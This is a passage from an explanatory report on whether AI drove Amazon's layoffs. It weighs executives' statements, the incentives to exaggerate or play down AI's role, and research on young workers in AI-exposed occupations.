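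Garman said Amazon was hiring 11,000 interns and new graduates in 2026, which is similar evidence. That is equal to more than a third of the jobs cut in the two large rounds, and it suggests that Amazon still has work for junior staff. However, interns usually stay for only a few months, and Garman did not say how many of the 11,000 were interns or give figures for earlier years.

### Why a company might exaggerate or play down AI's role

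Most AI-washing overstates AI's role in layoffs. Companies are tempted to do this because admitting they hired too many people means admitting bad management, while crediting AI with making them more efficient sounds like progress and may please investors. Amazon has an additional reason to exaggerate, because it sells AI tools to other companies and its own savings would help advertise them.

Executives may also talk about AI and job losses to pressure employees into using AI. Fortune (2025) raised the possibility that Jassy wrote his June memo because parts of Amazon were resisting the technology and needed public prompting. Employees who hear that the workforce will shrink, and that people who embrace AI will be "well-positioned", have a strong incentive to start using it.

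Companies have equally good reasons to play down AI's role. Employees are unlikely to help improve a tool if they think it will take their jobs. Politicians and the public may also be more hostile to a company that replaces people with software than to one that removes bureaucracy. Axios reported that the October 2025 layoffs had set off panic about AI destroying jobs, so Jassy had reason to be reassuring two days later.

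Amazon has mostly denied that AI was responsible for the cuts, so its official statements are not AI-washing in the usual sense. Jassy's denial deserves some weight because Mahaney had practically invited him to tell investors that AI was saving Amazon money on staff, and he declined. But he left himself room to give a different answer later, and he has never withdrawn his forecast that AI would shrink the corporate workforce.

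### What studies of the wider job market can add

Research on AI and employment can show whether replacement is plausible, but not why one company cut particular jobs. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

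If Amazon followed the same pattern, we would expect it mainly to hire fewer young people for jobs such as programming. But its best-documented cuts, those on the Washington lists, included directors, senior managers and experienced engineers, and Garman says the company is still recruiting thousands of graduates. Amazon's layoffs therefore illustrate these findings poorly, but they don't contradict them, because an average across many employers can include very different decisions at each one.

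A study of Amazon itself would need internal company records. Researchers could compare teams that adopted AI tools early with similar teams that adopted them late, to see whether the early adopters maintained their output with fewer people. They would have to exclude teams whose projects Amazon had closed. Amazon presumably has most of the data but has not published such a comparison.
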